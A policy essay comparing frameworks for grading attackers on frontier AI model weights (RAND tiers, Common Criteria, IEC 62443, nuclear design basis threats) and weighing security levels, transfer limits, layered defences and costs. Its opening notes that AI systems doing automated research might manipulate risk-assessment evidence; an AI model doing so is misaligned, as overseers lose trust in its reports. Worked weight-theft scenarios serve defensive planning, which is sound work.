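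The same problem affects the evidence a developer uses to judge its models. Anthropic warns that at the automated-research threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results. It recommends considering that much of the key evidence may therefore be suspect.

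## Would another way of grading attackers work better?

RAND's scale gives every attacking operation a single grade from OC1 to OC5. Other fields plan for attackers differently. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, grades the attack instead of the attacker. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems set separate levels for different parts of a system. The US nuclear regulator describes the attackers that operators must be able to stop. A fourth alternative, written for AI, describes attackers by six attributes without combining them into one number. Each handles something that RAND's scale handles badly, but an AI company couldn't adopt any of them unchanged.

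### Common Criteria: points for the attack

Under Common Criteria, evaluators estimate how hard each possible attack on a product would be. They give the attack points for five factors set out in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and the total shows how capable an attacker would have to be.

To apply this to AI, compare two thefts of a one-terabyte model. In the first, an engineer who works on the systems that hold the weights copies them at one megabyte per second to stay under a transfer limit. This takes about eleven and a half days and requires only ordinary equipment. In the second, an outside team works for five months, including more than a month inside the company's network. The team needs experts in software exploits and hardware tampering, internal documents restricted to certain teams, and custom attack software.

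| Factor | Possible points | Engineer | Outside team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 2 | 15 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (known to only a few people) | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke kinds) | 0 | 7 |
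| **Total** | **0 to 57** | **9** | **47** |

A total of 0 to 9 is "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". The engineer's theft therefore falls in the lowest band, and the outside team's falls far into the highest. RAND would probably put both in OC3.

The engineer's score of zero for knowledge is debatable. The factor covers what the attack requires, and this theft requires sensitive information that the engineer already has from the job. Counting that information would add 7 points and move the theft up to Moderate. An AI version of the method would need a rule for this. Counting only what the attacker still has to obtain seems better, since insiders are dangerous because of the access they already have.

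A product fails the level it claims if even one attack within that level works. A successful attack rated at 9 points would make it fail at every level, so an AI developer couldn't make up for an easy theft by an insider with excellent defences against outsiders. The developer could still avoid failing by leaving insiders out of the written list of threats that evaluators start from.

Evaluators using this method also consider whether an attacker would be caught in time. In one of Common Criteria's examples, an attack takes two weeks, but regular patrols would discover the attacker sooner, so evaluators treat the attack as impossible. Similarly, if a developer were certain to notice unusual copying within a week, evaluators would rule out the engineer's slow theft. But they can't use this argument for a system that attackers can reach remotely, so it would apply better to isolated machines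 than to servers that handle customers' requests.

The scale works less well for the strongest attackers. The outside team's theft would still score 27, which is Beyond High, if the team needed only three months, one field of expertise, less closely guarded information, less than a month of access and equipment it could buy. Most outside thefts that a top-priority state operation could carry out but a criminal group could not would probably fall in this same band. The scale also stops adding points for time after six months and gives none for money or headcount.

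Because headcount is left out, the same jailbreak can get very different scores depending on team size. The jailbreak in the earlier example requires 2,000 hours of expert work. On a publicly available model, one expert would need about 50 weeks, which scores 25, or Beyond High. Ten experts could finish in five weeks, which scores 13, or Enhanced-Basic. Evaluators are supposed to assume the worst case for time, which presumably means the team. The score falls to zero once somebody publishes the jailbreak.

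That last change is an advantage of scoring attacks. If AI makes a theft faster or reduces the skill it requires, evaluators can lower the theft's score without redefining any tier of attacker. The methodology already allows for freely distributed tools replacing expertise. When evaluators assess a product built from parts that have already passed, they also reassess old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

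Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for particular technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a version for one type of product, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). A version for AI would need more bands at the top, and probably points for money and labour. Somebody would also need to test whether a theft that scores 40 is harder than one that scores 30.

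### IEC 62443: different levels for different parts

The IEC 62443 standards cover the control systems of factories, power grids and similar facilities. They define four security levels, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) says match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. The levels rise with the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation.

*IEC 62443 Standard*, a summary by the manufacturer Schneider Electric, gives examples for each level. The first level covers mistakes and casual violations by people with no attack skills, and the second covers an isolated hacker using simple means. The third covers groups with moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. The fourth covers highly motivated teams from several disciplines, such as those of a nation state.

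The first level has no counterpart on RAND's scale, where even the lowest tier, OC1, covers deliberate attacks. An employee who accidentally puts a model's weights in a public folder doesn't belong to any RAND tier, although the result could be as bad as a theft.

The four levels have the same weakness as RAND's tiers, because they are defined as if means, resources, skills and motivation rise together. The way the standards apply the levels is more useful for AI. ISA (2020), the US automation society's edition of one part of the standards, requires the owner to divide a system into "zones" and the "conduits" that connect them, then assess the risk to each and give each its own target level.

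A zone can also have different levels for different kinds of protection. IEC lists seven kinds: checking who users are, controlling what they can do, keeping the system intact, keeping data confidential, restricting data flows, responding to events, and keeping the system available. Its example is a zone rated (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), whose owner needs strong protection against tampering and interruptions but has few secrets to keep.

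The owner of the zone that stores an AI model's weights might choose almost the opposite, with level 4 for confidentiality and data flows but level 1 for availability. If the weights are unavailable for a day, the company loses money but the public is no less safe, whereas a loss of confidentiality is permanent. For the computers that train a model, keeping the system intact would matter more, since a saboteur could try to plant a hidden flaw without taking anything.

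Giving levels to conduits addresses a common way around strong defences. The Binance hackers used one engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to reach two other engineers' machines. A company that rated only the wallet engineers' machines might have missed that route, but having to rate every connection would at least have made it consider the route.

ISA also separates the security level an owner needs from the level its equipment can provide. AI companies' policies mostly describe the level needed. If companies reported both, outsiders could see whether a company that aims to stop a criminal group has equipment capable of doing so, although good equipment can still fail if staff set it up badly.

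An AI company that borrowed these standards should rename the levels. RAND and the industrial standard IEC 62443 both use "SL4", but with different requirements. A supplier could truthfully advertise a product as SL4 under IEC 62443, and a customer might wrongly assume that it met RAND's SL4.

### The nuclear industry: the state chooses the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that nuclear operators must defend against "with high assurance". These descriptions, called design basis threats, have been in its regulations since 1979. They cover theft of nuclear material and sabotage that would release radiation, and they apply to commercial power reactors and the most sensitive fuel facilities. Each operator designs its own defences, and the NRC reviews and approves the plans.

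After the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered stronger protection, and Congress later required it to revise the threats. The law, *Design basis threat rulemaking* (United States Code, 2014), allowed 18 months for a rulemaking already under way. It also listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider, including attacks by several coordinated teams, help from several employees, and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how the plant works.

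A design basis threat can therefore combine outsiders and insiders in a single attack. RAND's OC3 includes both criminal groups and insiders, but mostly as separate threats. For an AI company, a combined threat might be ten professional hackers helped by one engineer who can read the weights. That would be a harder test than either the hackers or the engineer alone.

The operator's responsibility has a limit. Under a 1967 rule, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, applicants for a reactor licence don't have to include measures "for the specific purpose" of protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a reprint of the newer regulations for advanced reactors, has the same exclusion. Defending the country against foreign enemies is normally the government's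 job, though the rule doesn't commit the government to stopping such an attack.

Because of the words "for the specific purpose", an operator still needs every measure that the design basis threat requires, even if the measure would also hinder a foreign army. Under a similar rule for AI, a company would still need multi-factor authentication, because it stops amateurs as well as states. The rule would excuse the company only from measures that it needed solely against foreign services.

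### Would the same division suit AI companies?

There is a good case for dividing responsibility this way. A company can't run a counterintelligence service, use government records to vet its staff, or be expected to repel soldiers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard already excludes states that target the company specifically, but no government has formally taken responsibility for stopping them. A rule like the NRC's would at least require someone to decide who is responsible.

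But foreign spying on technology companies is much more common than foreign attacks on US reactors. The leading states routinely carry out OC4 operations, so a standard that excluded all foreign governments would leave out many of the thieves most likely to want a frontier model.

Deterrence is also weaker against the theft of a model's weights. A government that attacked a reactor would have to expect retaliation because the attack would be obvious, but an intelligence service that copied weights secretly would have less to fear.

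Classifying attackers by identity would cause further trouble. Companies often can't tell whether a hacker works for a state, as North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show. It's also unclear whether a friendly government that spies on a US company counts as an enemy. The nuclear rule partly avoids this problem because it concerns which defences an operator has to build in advance, not who is to blame after an attack.

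For AI, it would be better to divide responsibility between companies and the government by how capable the operation is. A company might have to stop everything up to OC4, whether a criminal or a state was behind it, and share responsibility for OC5 with the government. The company's duty should shrink only where the government has accepted a specific task, such as vetting key staff, warning of planned operations or testing the defences. Otherwise, the company's defences would be weaker and the government would have done nothing to compensate.

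State control doesn't guarantee a demanding standard. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its detailed security rules with more flexible ones, while maintaining protection against "credible threats". It estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how much it discounted future savings.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for strong security at nuclear plants, objected to the proposal. According to its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), operators could replace their armed response forces with local police, and security forces would no longer have to prevent attacks that released more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*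 (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

The dispute shows that a regulator has to specify both the attacker and what the defender must prevent. For AI, a standard could require a company to prevent any copying of the weights, or only to prevent an attacker from getting away with a complete copy. A company could meet the second requirement even if an attacker stole half the weights.

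### Six attributes instead of one number

James Zhang, who surveyed how AI developers describe attackers, proposes grading them on six separate attributes. Five of the attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four. Zhang illustrates the method with two profiles, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a criminal group of five people:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
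|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Uses existing chat products | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | One person or a few | Institution with 100 or more people | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 | 3 |
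| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 | 2 |

The researcher works alone, has less than $1,000, and can use a shared university laboratory. They have graduate training and one to six months available. This person would probably be OC1 on RAND's scale because they have little money and no stated hacking skill, but that grade would not reflect the laboratory access and training that make them dangerous.

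The profile also helps a developer design its tests. The researcher already knows a lot of microbiology, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning and logistics. Participants in the trial should have PhDs or similar experience, because a trial with second-year undergraduates would measure help that this attacker doesn't need. The criminal group knows less about its targets, so the developer should test whether the model speeds up research on those targets.

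Some of Zhang's tiers have a better empirical basis than RAND's. Zhang based the money tiers on the costs of real operations. One study covered 40 terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the highest money tier preliminary because there are so few cases. Most of these figures predate capable AI, which may have made some operations cheaper.

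The time tiers combine two less comparable sources, one on how long terrorists spent planning and the other on how long hackers stayed in a network before discovery. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack. A hacker who spent six months preparing and two weeks in the network would appear in the second source as a two-week attacker.

Grading attackers on more attributes still requires judgment. Zhang gives the researcher a 2 for technical sophistication, which means being able to run and control one's own model. But the written description, of someone with little experience beyond ordinary chat products, fits a 1. This may be a slip, but two evaluators could easily disagree in the same way.

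The taxonomy doesn't fully solve the problem of insiders, either. Zhang counts an insider's position as "privileged" infrastructure, the second tier, while a group's own servers and laboratories are the third. For weight theft, an engineer's access to the right machine may help far more than any number of the attacker's own servers. A seventh attribute for access to the target would fit this case better.

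### A better description or a clear limit?

The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, compared with RAND's five tiers. This makes it possible to describe the researcher and the criminal group accurately, but hard to write a rule that covers every attacker up to a certain strength.

Unlike RAND's tiers, profiles can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. The criminal group scores higher than the researcher on four attributes, but the researcher has more knowledge and time. A requirement to withstand "the criminal group and anyone weaker" therefore wouldn't cover the researcher.

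Adding up the scores would produce a ranking that wouldn't mean much. The researcher's total is 13 and the group's is 15, so two more points for money would bring the researcher level with the group without making the researcher any better at hacking. Common Criteria has a milder form of this problem, because extra time can make up for a lack of expertise in the total even when it couldn't do so in a real attack.

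Zhang suggests instead holding companies to account by having them publish complete attacker profiles in their safety policies and having an independent body check that their tests match those profiles. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. But the independent body would check only whether the company had followed its own description, so a company that described a weak attacker could pass. Zhang leaves it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

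There is still a good argument for everyone using the same attributes. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. The correlations between their ratings were only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies chose to measure different things. If AI companies each designed their own profiles, the results could be just as hard to compare.

A short list of reference attackers would keep much of the detail and still give a rule a clear limit. For weight theft, the list might include an engineer acting alone, a criminal group that has bribed a contractor, and a state carrying out a standard operation. Each description would specify the attacker's skills, money, time and starting access, and the company would have to show that it could stop every attacker on the list. Misuse would need its own list, with people such as the graduate researcher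 and a novice using somebody else's jailbreak.

RAND's numbers would still be useful shorthand for the outside attackers on such a list, because they are easier to remember than a row of attributes and several companies already refer to them. But "SL3" alone would no longer be enough to show that a company could stop its own engineers.

The main weakness of a list is that companies may prepare only for the attackers on it. Evaluators could reduce this problem by scoring attacks as Common Criteria does and looking for easy ones the list missed. A company that wrote its own list could also leave out the engineers with access to the weights, as Anthropic did when it revised ASL-3, so a regulator or another independent body should have the final say on who is included.

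## How should protection rise from tier to tier?

RAND's 2024 study lists protective measures for each security level, and each list includes everything from the levels below. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern software and a large cloud provider. The higher levels restrict who and what can access the model weights.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the weights are** | On encrypted servers, never on laptops | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | In setups physically separate from everything else | On a fully disconnected network, except for copies that serve customers |
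| **Who can reach them** | The relevant development team | At most 100 people, through restricted tools | The same, with no phones or laptops nearby | The same, with supervision for everyone |
| **Limit on data leaving** | None | On some routes, for example 1 percent of the weights' size a year | On every connection, in hardware, for example 5 percent a year | Strict enough that even approved staff can't take out large amounts |
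| **Independent layers** | None required | Two | Four | Eight |

### From good practice to a disconnected network

SL2 mostly requires ordinary good security practice, applied everywhere. Staff computers must install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. Anyone who works with the weights logs in with a hardware security key, and an outside firm tries to break in before the company considers the system secure. The hard part is avoiding exceptions, such as the neglected test account that let hackers into Microsoft.

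At SL3, even authorised researchers can no longer read the weight files directly. RAND offers three ways for them to work. They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Up to 100 people could run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data, and up to 50 could work freely in a closed room, on a network with no outside connections. RAND would let only 20 people copy the weights.

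The checking has to be thorough because a function that looks harmless can expose all of a model's weights. If a tool returns a single weight on request, for example, a thief can run it billions of times.

From SL4 on, the company stops relying on software or general-purpose machines for its most important protections. Low-capacity cables limit how fast data can leave, and simple special-purpose chips handle every request from outside. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and may glue the USB ports shut. The chips that run the model should keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected area, a technique called confidential computing. RAND suspects a standard cloud service can't meet these requirements.

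SL5 adds protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret information. The company may use only hardware and software that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source, and it must protect its executives as well as its buildings. If a production system breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers have to wait.

### What a transfer limit achieves

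At SL4's example limit of 5 percent a year, copying all of a model's weights would take 20 years, but a thief may not need all of them. RAND warns that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. If a one-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes. A quarter of that is 62.5 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in 15 months at 50 gigabytes a year. RAND therefore advises developers setting the limit to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are.

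RAND's examples for SL3 show how much the exact limit matters. One is a total limit of 1 percent a year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. Another allows each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts, so a thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year. Two companies could both say that they limit transfers from their research systems even if one allowed 60 times as much as the other.

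Strict limits also make it harder to sell access to a model. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second if each token takes four bytes. A popular chat product needs far more. The developer could set a separate limit for each small group of machines, but then a thief who reached several groups could copy a different part of the model from each. RAND says setting the limit accurately needs more research.

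### Two, four and eight layers

RAND calls layers of defence independent if each should hold even when attackers have defeated all the others. If independent layers each fail 30 percent of the time, the chance that all of them fail drops quickly as the company adds layers, as the second column below shows. The other two columns show what happens when the failures are related.

| Layers | Failures are independent | Half the attackers are much stronger | 5 percent of attacks bypass every layer |
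|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Four | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Eight | 0.007% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

In the third column, strong attackers beat each layer half the time and weak ones a tenth of the time, so the average is still 30 percent. An attacker who has beaten three layers is probably strong, which makes the fourth layer more likely to fail. In the last column, one attack in 20 finds a weakness that all the layers share, so going from four layers to eight adds almost no protection.

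Layers of protection often share weaknesses. One administrator may be able to change the settings of every layer, or several layers may run on the same operating system. Layers may also depend on the same encryption standard, and they could all fail at once if that standard were broken. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2, 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

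Companies can design defenses so that they are less likely to fail together. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on links between buildings. This protects against a flaw in one supplier's product, but not against a flaw in a standard that both suppliers follow.

RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This demanding rule gives a company the chance to repair a layer while the others still work. Testers would also have to look for shared weaknesses, since a layer can pass its own test and still depend on the same administrator as the rest.

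### Many attempts

RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights, five independent attempts have a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a hundred have a 99 percent chance. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year across all their targets, so one of them could plausibly direct five at a single frontier developer.

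Real attempts are related, which can raise or lower the total risk. A defender who notices the first attack may close the gap it used. An attacker who fails may learn how the network is laid out and do better next time. The 5 percent may also reflect doubt about whether the system has any usable flaw. If so, the total risk stays near 5 percent even after a hundred attacks, because they will all fail if there is no flaw.

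A developer can't count on the favourable case. To keep the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds to 5 percent, it has to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 1 percent. For a hundred attempts, the limit is one in 2,000 for each. A defence that stops 19 attacks out of 20 has a failure rate of 5 percent, well above both limits.

### The SL5 Task Force's standard

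RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, similarly writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states.

The SL5 Task Force wants to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, published in March 2026, focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company can't add these at short notice.

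The SL5 network is designed mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research and is expected to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network therefore has no outside connections and supports only training, research and internal use.

Within this network, the systems that work directly with the weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave has to fit in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Experiments that an AI model writes for itself run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. A physical limit on the enclave's connections should keep the weights inside even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks.

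The buildings resemble those that governments use for secret intelligence. They have shielding against radio signals, double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

Chips are a harder problem because AI companies mostly buy them from others. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. New features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them while the next chips are still being designed.

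Among other large questions, the draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state. If none can, a company might be unable to train a single model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

The standard would let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but that may still be too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says it "seems likely" that AI will reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone achieves SL5. Anthropic has told its investors that it has already met its own version of the automated research threshold.

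### What protection companies have now

The best public information about current security levels is second-hand and disputed. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

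Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic. She said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Press accounts took this to mean that the companies can stop criminals but not states. If Rosen is right, that reading is generous, because a system at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates, and a company below that level may not be able to.

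Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the rating. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that neither its security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so the statement covers every flagship model Anthropic has released since then.

Outsiders have also got into OpenAI. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts in July. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Such programmes are an SL2 measure, so the incident shows a normal safeguard at work as well as a weakness. It doesn't show that the hackers could have taken the weights. SL3 assumes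 that attackers will sometimes control an employee's account and aims to stop them from taking the weights even then.

SL4 requires people who know how states attack, and the companies are hiring them. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Even government-grade protection can fail. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI tool called Artex to enter sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* describes the systems as classified. If they were, a company that adopted the government's rules for secret information, as SL5 recommends, still couldn't assume its weights were safe.

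### What stronger security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is thousands of times the $10 million budget of a standard state operation. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that only run models trained elsewhere.

Lost research time may matter more to developers. At SL4, a change to the code that guards the weights has to wait, for example for 24 hours, so that several people can see it and object. With a 24-hour wait, an engineer who needs ten tries to fix a fault in that code would take at least ten days. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity far more than the lower levels would, but its experts disagreed widely about by how much.

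Stricter protection makes some safety research harder. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, needs full access to the weights, so using it breaks even the SL3 rules. Researchers could still use it in a closed room on an isolated network, but only 50 people could have access.

If stronger security slowed a developer by 20 percent, after a year the developer would be 2.4 months behind where it could have been. That is a serious loss in a race where leads last a few months, but a thief who copies the weights can wipe out the whole lead at once.

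### Four rules for choosing a level

RAND defines the levels but doesn't say which one a given model needs. A developer could choose a level based on how bad the harm would be, who would gain most from the model, who might plausibly steal it, or what competitors do. These criteria lead to quite different levels for the same model.

| Rule | A model that tutors beginners in known weapons | A model that automates AI research |
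|---|---|---|
| **Severity of harm** | The top level, since many people could die | The top level |
| **Who would gain most** | SL1 or SL2, against beginners | SL4 or SL5, against states and rival developers |
| **Strongest plausible thief** | At least SL3, against criminals who might sell it | SL5, against a state's top-priority operation |
| **What competitors do** | About SL3, if the press reports are right | The same |

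Severity can help a developer decide how much to spend on protection, but not which attackers to expect. Setting protection by severity also requires numbers that the levels don't provide. If one model could do ten times as much harm as another, its chance of theft should be ten times lower to keep the expected harm equal, but nobody can say whether moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the chance that much.

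In 2025, Google DeepMind chose SL2 for models that could help with weapons, based on who would gain most from having them. This reasoning fails when thieves share what they steal. Suppose beginners have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing a model themselves, while a criminal group has a 20 percent chance of stealing it and, if it succeeds, a 25 percent chance of selling or leaking the copy. The beginners then have a 5 percent chance of getting the model through the group, 50 times their chance of stealing it themselves.

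States can also lose control of what they steal or build. The NSA lost control of a powerful hacking tool, and other hackers built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it from terrorists and rivals, so a leak is far from certain, but the rule treats the chance of one as zero.

Basing protection on **the strongest plausible thief** accounts for resale because the rule covers whoever takes the weights first. Anthropic recommends a version of this rule for its two most demanding thresholds. But if "plausible" is read literally, the rule would require SL5 for everything, because a leading state could probably steal almost any commercial model if it used one of its few OC5 operations.

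A better test is whether the model is worth the cost of the operation to the thief. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly 20 times the full budget of a standard state operation (OC4) to train, so judged by training cost alone, any frontier model is worth an OC4 operation, even if it is harmless. Few models are worth a $1 billion operation, but a model that can automate AI research might be.

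Combining two of the rules is probably best. Severity can determine which models need more than ordinary commercial protection, since the theft of a harmless model mostly hurts its owner. For dangerous models, the level of protection should depend on the strongest plausible thief.

### If competitors don't follow

Some arithmetic supports Anthropic's argument that a developer pausing alone may not make the world safer. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each model has an independent 30 percent chance of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is 83 percent. If one developer makes theft of its model impossible, that chance falls only to 76 percent. If all five instead cut their risk to 5 percent, it falls to 23 percent.

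The argument depends on the models being equally good. If one developer is well ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, so whether the thief gets one depends almost entirely on that developer's security. Anthropic's promise to delay its work if it has a clear lead is consistent with this, but the promise is hard to rely on because a developer often won't know how far ahead it is.

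A rule of matching competitors can also keep every company at SL3 for years, if each waits for strong evidence that the others have good security. Such evidence is hard to get, since companies keep the details of their security secret. Anthropic has rejected a rating of its own security because the assessors had no inside access, and it would lack the same access when judging OpenAI.

Critics see the same competitive pressure but draw different conclusions. Nevo calls it a "race to the bottom" and argues that market forces won't be enough, because companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Nevo wants the government to lead and fund a national programme. Mehta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Harjas goes further. US developers often justify racing by the need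 to stay ahead of China, but they would lose that lead if their models were stolen, so Harjas argues that they shouldn't push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states.

Harjas's argument is strongest for models that automate research, where the lead matters most. It works better as a case for a rule that binds all US developers than as advice to a single company, because a foreign state could steal from whichever developer carried on.

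Anthropic's argument also concerns pausing, but much of the work towards SL5 doesn't require a pause. A company can order secure chips, plan buildings and train staff while its research continues. Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both want to create the option of SL5 first and decide later whether to use it. Competitors' actions are a poor reason to delay preparations that take three years, though they are a fair reason to hesitate before cutting researchers off from the internet.

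Anthropic's policy partly reflects this distinction. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

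### How long is the protection worth having?

The progress of open-weight models limits what weight security can achieve, just as it limits safeguards against jailbreaks. AISI and Epoch AI estimate that these models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

A similar lag for a model whose main danger is that it tutors beginners would be a strong argument against very expensive protection. Keeping the weights safe for two years would delay misuse by only about six months if an open-weight model then offered the same help. A short lag also reduces the number of theft attempts that matter. A model with a 5 percent chance of being stolen each month has a 26 percent chance of being stolen within six months, but a 71 percent chance within two years. The developer would still need protection after six months, however, because by then it would probably have a newer model.

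A model can lag by different amounts in different fields, so the figures for hacking may not hold for biology or AI research. Open-weight models are probably even further behind the unreleased models that developers use internally, which may be the ones a state most wants to steal.

The gap depends partly on what closed developers allow others to learn from their models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, in this case training their models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. One of the six is Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, the model behind Epoch AI's estimate. The agencies say that distillation shortens development significantly. Securing the weights doesn't prevent it. If US developers blocked distillation, the gap would probably grow, and protecting the weights would become more valuable.

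A lead of a few months can also matter more than it seems. At the pace METR measured in November, a model six months ahead of another can complete tasks about three times as long. If a stolen model can speed up AI research, the thief could use the lead to build a better one. A short lag is therefore a good reason to limit spending on protecting models that mainly help beginners, but not models that automate research.

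### A checklist or a stated chance?

RAND defines each security level by the attacks a company expects to stop, which at SL3 means most OC3 operations. A company could also claim SL3 because it has put every measure on the list in place, but RAND offers its lists only as a starting point.

Auditors can check a list of requirements, for example by counting the people who can copy the weights and measuring how fast data leaves. But a company may meet every requirement with layers of defense that share a weakness, while another may fail several and be safer because it found better methods.

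Stating the probability that protection will hold would cover what the list leaves out. For example, a developer might claim a 90 percent chance that no OC4 operation gets a usable copy of the weights within two years, assuming ten attempts. This specifies the attacker, the asset, the period and the number of attempts. It is also a demanding claim, because if the attempts are independent, each can have only about a 1 percent chance of success.

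Nobody could prove such a claim by testing alone. To be 95 percent confident that an attack's chance of success is no more than 1 percent, testers would need to fail about 300 times in a row. At $10 million for each realistic OC4 operation, that would cost $3 billion. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. If all four attacks in a year failed, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the chance of success is no more than 53 percent.

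The number would therefore have to be a judgement, informed by the checklist, tests of each layer and the record of past attacks. Such a judgement is easy to inflate, so outsiders should see the reasoning behind it. The developer should also update the number as attackers' AI tools improve.

Even so, a stated chance of theft defines a level better than a checklist does, because tests can show that the stated chance is wrong. If the chance per attempt were 1 percent, four exercises would have only about a 4 percent chance of producing at least one successful theft, so a single success would be strong evidence against the developer's number. A company that had promised only to complete a checklist could lose its weights without breaking its promise.
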